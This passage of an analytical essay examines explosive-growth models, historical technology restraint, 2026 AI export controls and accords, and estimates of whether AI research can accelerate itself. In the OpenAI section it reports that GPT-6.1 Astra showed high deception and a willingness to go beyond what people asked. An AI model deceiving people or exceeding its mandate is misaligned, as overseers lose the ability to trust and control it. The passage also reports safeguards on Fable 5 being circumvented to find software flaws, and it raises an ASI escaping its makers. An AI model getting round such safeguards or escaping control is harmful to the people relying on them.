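The table of multipliers also shows why the speed of automation matters so much. In the middle column, σ is one half. If the share of spending on unautomated tasks starts at 50 percent and shrinks by 2 percent of itself each year, roughly the pace at which machines have taken over human tasks since 1950, output grows by about 2 percent a year. If the share instead halves every year, output doubles every year. The bottlenecks are equally strong in both cases, but faster automation removes each one before it can hold growth back for long.

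Davidson, Halperin and colleagues rely on this possibility when they find that growth can explode despite bottlenecks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) points out that it also separates them from the two Joneses and Tonetti. But the rate has to hold until every task is automated. If 5 percent of spending goes to tasks that machines can never do, output in this example stops at ten times its starting level, however quickly the other tasks are automated.

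There is no agreed reason to expect automation to proceed at a constant rate. AI may automate the easiest tasks first, leaving the difficult ones. But better AI could speed up automation of the remaining tasks, as it does in the Jones and Tonetti simulations.

### Where the models agree

The two sides have more in common than you would expect from their forecasts. In the Jones and Tonetti model, too, growth explodes if machines can do every task, including building more machines. But if people always have to do some essential task, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at it, which Jones and Tonetti put at about 0.5 percent a year.

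*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) defines a task as a bottleneck if total output can grow without limit only when the amount of that task done, or the value of doing a little more of it, also grows without limit. If machines could never do one essential physical task, human work would still be needed even with unlimited computing power.

Between these extremes, people's share of the tasks could shrink towards zero without ever reaching it. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, study an economy in which machines learn from the data that production generates. Where automation eventually becomes complete, the last stretch is always slow. The human share follows a power law, so it might halve in ten years, then take 20 more to halve again, and then another 40. Growth still explodes if people keep investing in more machines, although wages stagnate. A long tail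 of difficult tasks therefore doesn't by itself rule out explosive growth.

The models also share the result that the range of tasks machines can do matters more than how well they do them. An AI far beyond human level at thinking but unable to do laboratory work might meet some definitions of superintelligence and still speed up most sciences only a few times over. Less intelligent machines that could do nearly every task might speed them up much more.

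Growth statistics may not show for a long time how far automation will eventually go. Jones and Tonetti ran their slower simulation three ways: with machines eventually doing every task, with people keeping 3 percent of tasks forever, and with the human share shrinking towards zero. Economic growth is almost identical in all three for the next 75 years. It would be more useful to track how quickly machines take over tasks that only people can do now, starting with those that slow down research.

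## Whether societies can forgo a technology this valuable

The more tasks machines can do, the more a country gives up by refusing them. Barnett and colleagues think such a refusal can last only if the technology has a good substitute or brings its advantages slowly. Otherwise, they expect someone to build it anyway.

The inevitability claim needs only one builder. Most historical attempts at restraint had an easier aim, which was to stop a technology from spreading after someone had built it. Six of them turned out as follows:

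| Technology | Result | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Regulated, and abandoned in a few countries | More than 30 years without a new reactor project in the United States |
| Nuclear weapons | Invention not prevented, spread limited | Nine owners after about 80 years |
| Biological weapons | Given up by most countries that had them | Since 1975, with a huge secret violation until about 1992 |
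| Human cloning | Prevented so far | About 30 years |
| Strong encryption | Exports regulated, commercial use abroad delayed | Less than ten years |
| British textile machinery | Spread delayed | Perhaps 20 years, under a ban that lasted almost 70 |

### Nuclear power and nuclear weapons

Some countries that had other ways to generate electricity have held back from nuclear power. American companies started building no new reactors between the late 1970s and 2013, though this was partly because of high costs and slow growth in demand rather than deliberate restraint. In 1978 Austrians voted, by 50.5 to 49.5 percent, not to switch on a reactor their country had already built, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. All three countries could burn coal or gas instead. France had little of either and built dozens of reactors, which now supply about two thirds of its electricity.

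Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons the real test, because no other weapon comes close to their power. The United States built the first in 1945 and lost its monopoly to the Soviet Union four years later. Britain, France and China had followed by 1964, and Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea have since built their own. No one prevented the bomb's invention, and the countries that had it early failed to keep their rivals from getting it.

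Restraint has worked much better at limiting how many countries have the bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but today there are nine. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory. Sweden, Switzerland, South Korea, Taiwan, Argentina and Brazil all took steps toward a bomb and stopped. Japan could almost certainly build a bomb but never has.

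A determinist can reply that many of these countries had a substitute, because the United States promised to defend them with its own nuclear weapons. This explains Japan and South Korea well, but it is less convincing for Sweden and Switzerland, which were neutral. Countries might likewise accept an ally's ASI in place of their own, which would reduce the number of builders but not to zero. If a single ASI could escape its makers and harm everyone, limiting ASI to nine countries, as with nuclear weapons, would not be enough.

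### Biological weapons and human cloning

Barnett and colleagues don't discuss biological weapons, which several countries had developed by the 1960s. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and a treaty banning countries from developing or stockpiling them took effect in 1975. The test works fairly well here too, because the United States still had nuclear weapons, and commanders had little use for a weapon that takes days to work and may infect their own troops.

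The Biological Weapons Convention had no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff, until about 1992. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments argued for years about whether to believe them, and a secret ASI project might need far less time than that to succeed.

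Scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and a team in China has since cloned monkeys by a similar method. As far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a person. Barnett and colleagues argue that this is because the benefits would come too slowly to be tempting, which seems right. A government that cloned its best physicist would have to wait more than twenty years before the clone could work as a physicist.

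A related norm, against creating babies from gene-edited embryos, has already failed once. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. A court later jailed him for three years, too late to prevent the births. One small team broke the norm even though almost every other scientist in the field had held back.

### Encryption and British machinery

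In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free program for encrypting email, which soon spread abroad over the internet. The United States classed strong encryption as a munition, so federal investigators spent about three years examining whether he had broken export rules, then dropped the case. The government also promoted the Clipper Chip, a device that would have let it read encrypted messages. Michael Aaron Cody writes in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) that by 1996 officials had moved most commercial encryption to looser controls because they had seen that they couldn't contain published mathematics.

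Barnett and colleagues say these efforts collapsed within five years. That is about right for the Clipper Chip, but export limits forced American companies to sell weakened products abroad for most of the 1990s, until the government lifted most of the remaining limits in 2000.

Britain began banning the export of textile machinery in 1774 and repealed the ban in 1843. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice at an English cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789, having memorized the designs. By the end of the next year he had spinning machines running in Rhode Island, about two decades after Richard Arkwright patented the original in England. The ban may not have caused much of that delay, because America also had few mechanics who could build such machines.

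In both cases, a single country was trying to keep an advantage over others. Britain was not trying to give up spinning machines itself. These failures are good evidence that knowledge leaks, but they are little evidence of what would happen if every country able to build a technology agreed not to.

### How strong the determinists' test is

None of the six cases clearly shows people permanently forgoing a technology that offered quick and overwhelming advantages. But only nuclear weapons clearly offered such advantages to the first country to get them, and Americans built them during a world war, fearing that Germany would succeed first. This single case is weak evidence that societies will always develop such technologies.

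The test also assumes a fixed supply of substitutes. Drago's example of renewable energy suggests that people can create a substitute for something they want to give up. Cheap human-level AI researchers or narrow AI systems might similarly make ASI easier to forgo.

The test doesn't explain why anyone would build an ASI they expected to lose control of, unless they feared a rival who had misjudged the risk.

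### What makes AI easier or harder to restrain

*On Inevitability* argues that ASI is much less inevitable than the spread of nuclear weapons once looked. Even North Korea built a bomb, whereas only the United States and China are seriously competing in AI. The essay counts two companies at the frontier, both in the same city, and says they must spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance it slightly. A small group of researchers moves between the same few employers. Two is a low count, since six companies signed the White House's AI accord in September, but six is still few enough for them all to meet together.

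The supply chain also makes AI development easier to restrict. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to print the very fine patterns on the most advanced chips. Cody accepts that restrictions on these machines have slowed China's progress in high-end computing. Chips are physical objects made in a few factories, and the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, so both are hard to hide.

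All this makes a ban easier to enforce if governments want one, but that may not last. A technology can start out concentrated and then spread as knowledge and equipment improve. In 1945 only one country could build a nuclear weapon, but others later did.

Other features of AI make it harder to restrain than nuclear weapons. A trained model is a file that a thief can quickly send across a border. The chips that might train an ASI also run ordinary services, while highly enriched uranium has far fewer peaceful uses. An inspector who finds a data centre therefore still has to work out what its computers are doing.

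A ban also has to define what it forbids, which would be much harder for superintelligence than it was for hacking software. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 41 countries, tried to cover software for breaking into computers. Cody recounts that the definition accidentally included the tools security companies use to test their clients' defences, and that the US Commerce Department withdrew its proposed rule after strong objections.

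Finally, each small improvement in AI can earn its developer money immediately, whereas half a nuclear bomb is useless. People enforcing a ban on ASI would have to stop profitable research before the danger was obvious, and the companies involved would always have a reason to ask for one more improvement.

### Falling costs and the reach of a ban

A permanent ban might become harder to maintain as AI gets cheaper to run. Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year, which they calculate by multiplying the yearly gains from hardware (1.5 times) and algorithms (3 times) and rounding down. The prices companies charge for a given level of performance have recently fallen faster, by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, though competition between suppliers explains part of that.

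The middle column below applies the fourfold fall to a workload that costs $1 billion today. The right-hand column shows a frontier project whose budget starts at the same $1 billion but grows 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of investment in AI hardware.

| Years from now | Today's $1 billion workload | New frontier project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 2 | $63 million | $6.3 billion |
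| 5 | $980,000 | $98 billion |
| 8 | $15,000 | $1.5 trillion |
| 10 | $954 | $9.5 trillion |

If the cost of a workload falls fourfold every year, it will be about 1.05 million times lower after ten years. At first, only governments and giant companies can afford the workload. An organisation with $1 million could afford it in five years, and a person with $10,000 in a little over eight. If the workload were dangerous enough to ban, inspectors would start by watching a few companies but eventually have to watch almost everyone.

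A limit on computing power would have the same problem. Suppose a treaty capped the amount of computation used to train a model. If training algorithms kept improving threefold a year, then after ten years a training run at the cap would achieve what takes about 59,000 times as much computation today. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap to stop capability from rising.

They could also try to slow the fall in costs by restricting chip development or the publication of new algorithms. If costs only halved each year, the organisation with $1 million would have to wait ten years instead of five. The ban would stay effective for longer, but the restrictions would also hold back many harmless uses of computing.

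New frontier systems may still be expensive, because the estimate is for repeating a fixed piece of work, and more advanced systems may need much more computing power. In the right-hand column, the cost of frontier systems rises every year. The last figure is more than a quarter of American GDP, so growth at that rate would have to slow before then. The first ASI would therefore probably take a huge project that is relatively easy to find. Cheap copies would become the main worry after someone had built an ASI, or after researchers had learned how to build one.

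Nobody knows what the first ASI would cost. If it would cost $100 trillion with today's methods, it is unaffordable for now, but if that cost fell fourfold every year, it would be about $95 million after ten years. The fourfold rate may not apply to ASI, because researchers have measured it only for things that AI can already do. Companies find many of the ways to cut costs while building frontier systems, so a ban on building them would probably also slow the decline in cost.

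### The export controls of June 2026

The US government briefly forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Three days later the government banned foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

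Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it find flaws in software. Anthropic tested less capable models and found that several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. It trained a filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases and promised the government earlier access to future models. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day, although only selected organisations could use Mythos 5.

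Cody concludes that the controls were hard to sustain because people could get similar capabilities elsewhere. Any rule that applies to one company has this problem, but officials may also have lifted the controls because they had obtained the safeguards they wanted. The episode is good evidence that a government can take a leading model off the market almost immediately, but weak evidence about stopping development, because the order restricted who could use the models and didn't forbid Anthropic from training better ones.

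The US government has been more reluctant to adopt general rules. According to Just Security, President Trump pulled a draft executive order in May, hours before he was due to sign it, over concerns that it could slow American companies competing with China. The version he signed in June cut the time for government review of a new model from 90 days to 30 and stated that the review was not mandatory.

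In practice, the government seems to have more control than the order suggests. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The administration reportedly completed its "voluntary framework" in August but did not publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. In October the framework was still secret, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

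### OpenAI slows down

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks that year. It also put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The company's two main reasons were a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early signs that its upcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. Of the precautions, monitoring alone used about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

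On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company's head of safety systems said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model's successor, 50 days later, on 17 November.

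A company in a race gave up a finished product at a real cost, though no law required it to. But it replaced the product within two months. Barnett and colleagues say that people can delay a technology, and this was a short delay before a better model.

OpenAI's restraint may also depend on its rivals. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company's updated safety framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI now wants rules that would bind its rivals too. Writing for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) calls for mandatory national safety requirements and for international standards on when development should slow or stop. He would apply the national requirements only to the few companies building the most capable systems, but he also expects models from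 around the world to approach today's frontier. As dangerous systems became cheaper to build, rules limited to a few companies would cover a shrinking share of them unless governments extended the rules to more developers.

### Voluntary promises and proposed bans

The White House announced its accord with AI companies on 29 September. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised it as a way of working with companies instead of regulating them. The accord had no deadlines until early December, when SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to a timetable. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical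 safety controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company also aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then.

The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of these steps limits how capable a model may be, but they might make a later limit easier to enforce, because governments would need auditors who already knew how to inspect these companies.

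*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September, would go much further. It would permanently ban ASI and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. It proposes prison sentences of up to 20 years and the "corporate death penalty" for companies that break the law. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to prevent ASI elsewhere.

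Its definition of ASI includes any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, which would cover AGI as well. A low threshold leaves a margin for error, since developers would have to stop well before a system could overpower anyone. But it would also make the ban a much larger sacrifice, because the country would give up the cheap human-level machines that might otherwise have substituted for ASI.

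In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, although employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it. It had not become law by early December, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in January 2027. Reason magazine reported in November that Casar wanted the next Congress to prioritise a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

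China is also preparing new rules. Its economic planning agency promised on 3 November to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to the news site ifeng. This suggests that Beijing wants more control over how companies build AI, but safety standards fall far short of a decision not to build ASI. They could still help with an agreement, since two governments that already inspect their own companies would have evidence to share with each other.

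### How to tell whether restraint is working

It would weaken the determinists' case if a company left a profitable capability unbuilt for years after a rival had it, or if the United States and China allowed each other's inspectors into their data centres. A pause of a few weeks can't settle the argument, because both sides expect pauses. The reaction to the first serious violation of an agreement would be especially informative. If the other governments punished the violator and kept to the agreement, that would be a good sign that restraint could last. If they restarted their own projects, restraint would have failed even though every government had once wanted it.

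Several developments would also be early signs of failure. A company might weaken its safety requirements after a competitor's release, or raise a danger threshold just as its models approached it. Companies might keep their strongest models for internal use, in which case rules on releases would no longer slow development. And if small developers reproduced frontier capabilities sooner each year while the law still applied only to the largest companies, the ban would cover a shrinking share of the developers with those capabilities.

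The accord will be a better test once an auditor objects to a model that a company badly wants to release. If the company delays the release even as a rival overtakes it, the promise will have had some force, but it will have had very little if the company replaces the auditor or releases the model anyway and the government does nothing.

The size of the largest training runs is also a useful measure, but only if it is clear what limits them. Runs might stop growing because companies had agreed to limit them, or because they could not get enough chips, electricity or money. If companies kept their runs small despite having idle chips and spare cash, restraint would be the more likely explanation.

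## Whether AI research can keep speeding itself up

A country would lose the most by refusing superintelligence if AI research could keep speeding itself up, because a small lead might then become a huge one within months. AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Economists have used these figures to estimate how strong the software feedback loop is now and what could make it stronger.

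### How much AI research AI already does

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects many of these figures. Its authors include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

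For the second kind of figure, Anthropic sorted its model development into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) notes that the company published only totals, so outsiders can't see which tasks people still do.

The code figure can overstate gains in productivity. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in October 2025 that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code that is worth very little. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, but this figure can overstate productivity gains for the same reason.

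How companies use their chips may be better evidence, since chips are scarce. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. The company presumably found them useful, but the share could still be small if it started close to zero.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a model into engineering and research. AI is further along in engineering, but it is improving at research too. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff, Claude Mythos Preview's were better 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. But GPT-6 still couldn't solve some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which take human researchers hours or days.

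### Whether progress is already faster

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did in the two years before. A new training method is a more likely cause than AI speeding up AI research, because the acceleration began before companies had useful coding agents and coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning.

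A second jump came with Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports Anthropic's estimates of how much faster the index was then rising. Growth was 1.86 times as fast as before if the new trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it began one model later, with Opus 4.6. The estimate more than doubles when the starting point moves by one model, so it is weak evidence about any lasting trend.

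Anthropic's staff also said that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts this and disputes how much such a gain would speed up AI progress. It guesses that the pace of progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast. The forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, puts the speed-up needed for this doubling at around eight times, and Anthropic's statement implies about 40 times. The required speed-up should be higher if progress depends more on computing power than on labour.

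### Estimating the returns to research effort

These figures describe a loop that still includes many people. To judge what would happen after full automation, researchers estimate *r*, the returns to research effort. When progress is steady, *r* is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles every year and research effort doubles every two years, each doubling of effort comes with two doublings of efficiency, so *r* is 2.

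Chan and colleagues rely on estimates published in 2025 by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied three subfields of AI. Their central estimates of *r* run from 1.2 to 1.9, all high enough for progress to accelerate, but the uncertainty is large. For language models, the central estimate is 1.89, with a 90 percent interval of about 1.07 to 3.21, the only one of the three intervals entirely above 1. For computer vision, the central estimate is 1.26, with an interval of 0.73 to 2.09. The interval for the third subfield is 0.38 to 2.71. An earlier study of computer chess put *r* at 0.83.

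Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield. If a count leaves out a neighbouring field whose researchers also contributed, and that field grew at a different rate, the estimate of *r* will be too high or too low.

A more serious problem is that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves performance a great deal in large training runs but only a little in small ones. Some of the apparent return to research may therefore come from having more chips. This bias matters most for the software feedback loop, which the estimates are meant to describe, because that loop assumes a fixed stock of chips.

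Other errors push the estimates in the opposite direction. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better tools. They also treat a more capable model as equivalent to a larger number of weaker ones, although one brilliant researcher may achieve what no number of mediocre ones could. On present evidence, an *r* slightly above 1 is a reasonable guess, but a value below 1 would not be very surprising.

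### From returns to a tenfold speed-up

Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed AI progress, it would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation.

They begin with the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, 1.40 for λ (how much extra researchers speed up progress) and 1.01 for β (how quickly ideas get harder to find). The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76 percent as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the current pace, nine doublings take 17 months and make progress slightly more than ten times as fast.

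A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Most other models, including Tadepalli's, assume that λ can't exceed 1, because of duplicated effort. The table shows what happens to the calculation when λ is lower but *r* stays the same:

| λ | β | r | Doublings needed | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 9 | 17 months |
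| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 12 | 23 months |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | 1.39 | 20 | 37 months |

The ratio of λ to β determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between them determines how quickly. In the bottom row, software would have to become about a million times as efficient, which is about 20 doublings, before progress was ten times as fast. The rough comparison with human learning given earlier suggests there may be room for only about 17 doublings, so the acceleration might end before progress became that fast.

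In all three rows, progress starts at today's pace. Full automation would probably also bring an initial jump in research labour, which would shorten the times.

Toby Ord's philosophy paper *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) instead uses *r* for 1 + λ − β, the power to which efficiency is raised in the equation for its rate of improvement. Both versions of *r* equal 1 when λ equals β, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates. Otherwise they usually differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the ratio λ/β is 1.5 and Ord's exponent is 1.2. With Chan and colleagues' averages, both are about 1.39, but only because β is close to 1.

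### Whether researchers can replace experiments

The tenfold calculation assumes that automated researchers never run short of computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to test this by estimating the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

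If it is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce computing power by designing better experiments, and the usual condition applies (*r* above 1). If it is below 1, adding researchers eventually achieves almost nothing, and the software feedback loop could explode only if ideas got easier to find as the field advanced. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

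The study examined how companies responded to prices. Computing power got much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over the period, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, the data give an elasticity of 2.58, meaning that when wages rose by 1 percent relative to the price of computing, companies used about 2.58 percent more computing per employee. That would make computing and researchers good substitutes.

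Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which researchers need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the newest ones, so progress depends on how many such experiments a company can afford. Each unit of computation got cheaper, but the largest models grew so fast that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that they couldn't do without the experiments. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

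Both estimates fit the same history of prices and spending, and more data of the same kind may not settle which is right. That depends on how well small experiments predict what will work in large models. Forethought argues that better algorithms have made experiments cheaper in the past and could continue to do so. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, cheaper experiments don't help, because better algorithms improve the experiments and the frontier models by the same factor, so the test models stay just as small relative to the frontier.

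The data are also thin, with only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. For research computing, Whitfill and Wu had a single report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also uncertain, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold, when they calculated computing prices another way.

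Some algorithms may also be useless without enough computing power. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. If training compute stays at 100, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 does nothing. They add that companies may have found algorithms suited to large models because they were building large models. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for other kinds of algorithms.

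The best test would be for a company to randomly vary how much labour and computing power its research teams get and see which makes more difference. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions, such as using AI systems in place of human researchers or asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff or twice the chips.

### A threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

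Cunningham and colleagues also ask how much each improvement in AI helps researchers today, before full automation, and whether that help is enough for progress to accelerate without more chips or people.

They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, on which one point is the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. The calculation has three parts:

- How much does software improve when research effort grows? They assume that both have been tripling each year, so the return is 1.
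- How much does capability improve when software does? Past models suggest that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.
- How much does research effort grow when capability improves by a point? Hardly any data exist, so they work out what the answer would have to be.

To sustain the loop, each point must make research about 15 percent more productive. At that rate, 4.5 points roughly double research effort, which is enough to produce the next doubling of software efficiency. At 9 percent a point, the same 4.5 points raise research effort by only about 47 percent, and the loop weakens with each pass.

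The 9 percent figure is their estimate for the period since coding agents arrived in early 2025, during which the index has risen by 16 points. If AI made no difference to productivity at the start and has now made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, each point corresponds to a productivity gain of about 9 percent. For the average to be 15 percent, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold.

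Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, because staff reported it themselves. It also covers only people's own work, which is just part of what research needs. Both problems suggest the true average is below 9 percent. But an average over the whole period hides any recent increase, and they think the value of each point is rising. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

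The threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate that it grows tenfold when every kind of software improvement is counted. Changing only that rate in their formula lowers the threshold from 15 to about 7 percent, so the loop might already sustain itself. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year because companies are running so many AI coders, the threshold rises again. Their numbers best support the conclusion that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, but one better measurement could change that.

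### Efficiency and capability

Most of these models treat an improvement in AI as an increase in the number of AIs. Ord points out that such a model describes an "efficiency explosion", in which the same chips run more and more AI researchers of fixed ability, and doesn't model rising intelligence. He regards it as roughly a lower bound, because the AIs could also choose to make themselves more intelligent.

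Tadepalli thinks the simplification can mislead. Alec Radford led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and the standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Radford. Tadepalli's own model separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing power gets done on those tasks. (Doing the same task better counts as efficiency in this model, though in ordinary speech it would be a gain in capability.)

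AI has to improve fast enough in both efficiency and the range of tasks it can do. If it becomes extremely efficient but can't do some tasks, such as choosing good projects, those tasks hold up everything else, as in the weak-link models of the economy. If it learns to do every task but gets no cheaper to run, companies have to spread the same chips over more and more work.

Tadepalli estimates that AI efficiency, the work AI can do with a given amount of computing power, grows about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grows about 2.4-fold. That makes the return 1.07, barely above the 1 needed for acceleration.

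Capability is harder to measure because there is no public list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of how long a task can be, in human working time, for AI to complete it with a 50 percent success rate. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. If people still did 40 percent of the work, one doubling would cut that to 16 percent and another to about 6 percent. After allowing for the part of the trend that came from more computing power, Tadepalli gets a return of 3.45 for capability.

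That estimate assumes that a task's length is a good measure of how hard it is for AI. In tests, leading models can finish some week-long tasks, yet Anthropic counted only 26 percent of its development work as automated in August. Most AI research may consist of even longer tasks, or something besides length may make the research hard for AI.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. Progress accelerated in 49 percent of them. In 37 percent only efficiency improved too slowly, in 7 percent only capability did, and in another 7 percent both did. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as a probability, because the data are too noisy and come from AI development before much of it was automated. The model also leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments, which would make acceleration less likely.

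The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty, while learning all the other quantities together would remove only 24 percent. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold also depends heavily on this rate. AI companies could narrow the range considerably by publishing how much computation they need to reach a given level of performance each year.

### Narrow gains and short spurts

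The feedback loop needs AI that is good at improving AI, but not necessarily at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that AI will improve quickly at tasks with fast, clear tests of success, such as optimising code or proving theorems, and much more slowly at the messier tasks that make up most of the economy. A self-sustaining acceleration could then produce AI that is superhuman at programming and mathematics but is not an ASI. The researchers also say that a narrow system might discover a far better way of learning, which would quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

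An acceleration might also be brief. If AI can improve only one of two equally costly stages of training, the total cost can fall by half at most. Some improvements also have a limit. If a program already gets half of the performance its chips are capable of, better programming can at most double its speed on those chips. Progress would speed up while AI made such gains and then slow down, unless AI had meanwhile learned to improve the other parts.

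### Generation time and training runs

The research equation treats improvement as continuous. Ord argues that this leaves out an important limit, because AI improves in steps. Each system helps build its successor, but people or machines have to finish that successor and start using it before it can help build the next one.

If each pass through the loop takes at least a week, no more than about 52 passes fit into a year. Each pass adds a finite amount to capability, so capability is still finite at the end of the year, no matter how fast the gains grow. Capability can therefore grow towards infinity in a finite time only if the time per pass shrinks towards zero.

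The time each pass takes also has to shrink fast enough. Halving it on every pass is enough, which is why the endless series of doublings fits into two years. But if successive passes take 12 months, 6 months, 4 months, 3 months and so on (12 divided by the number of the pass), the total time grows without limit, and capability never becomes infinite. Ord proves that when the times shrink fast enough, the gains on each pass don't need to grow, as long as capability has no ceiling.

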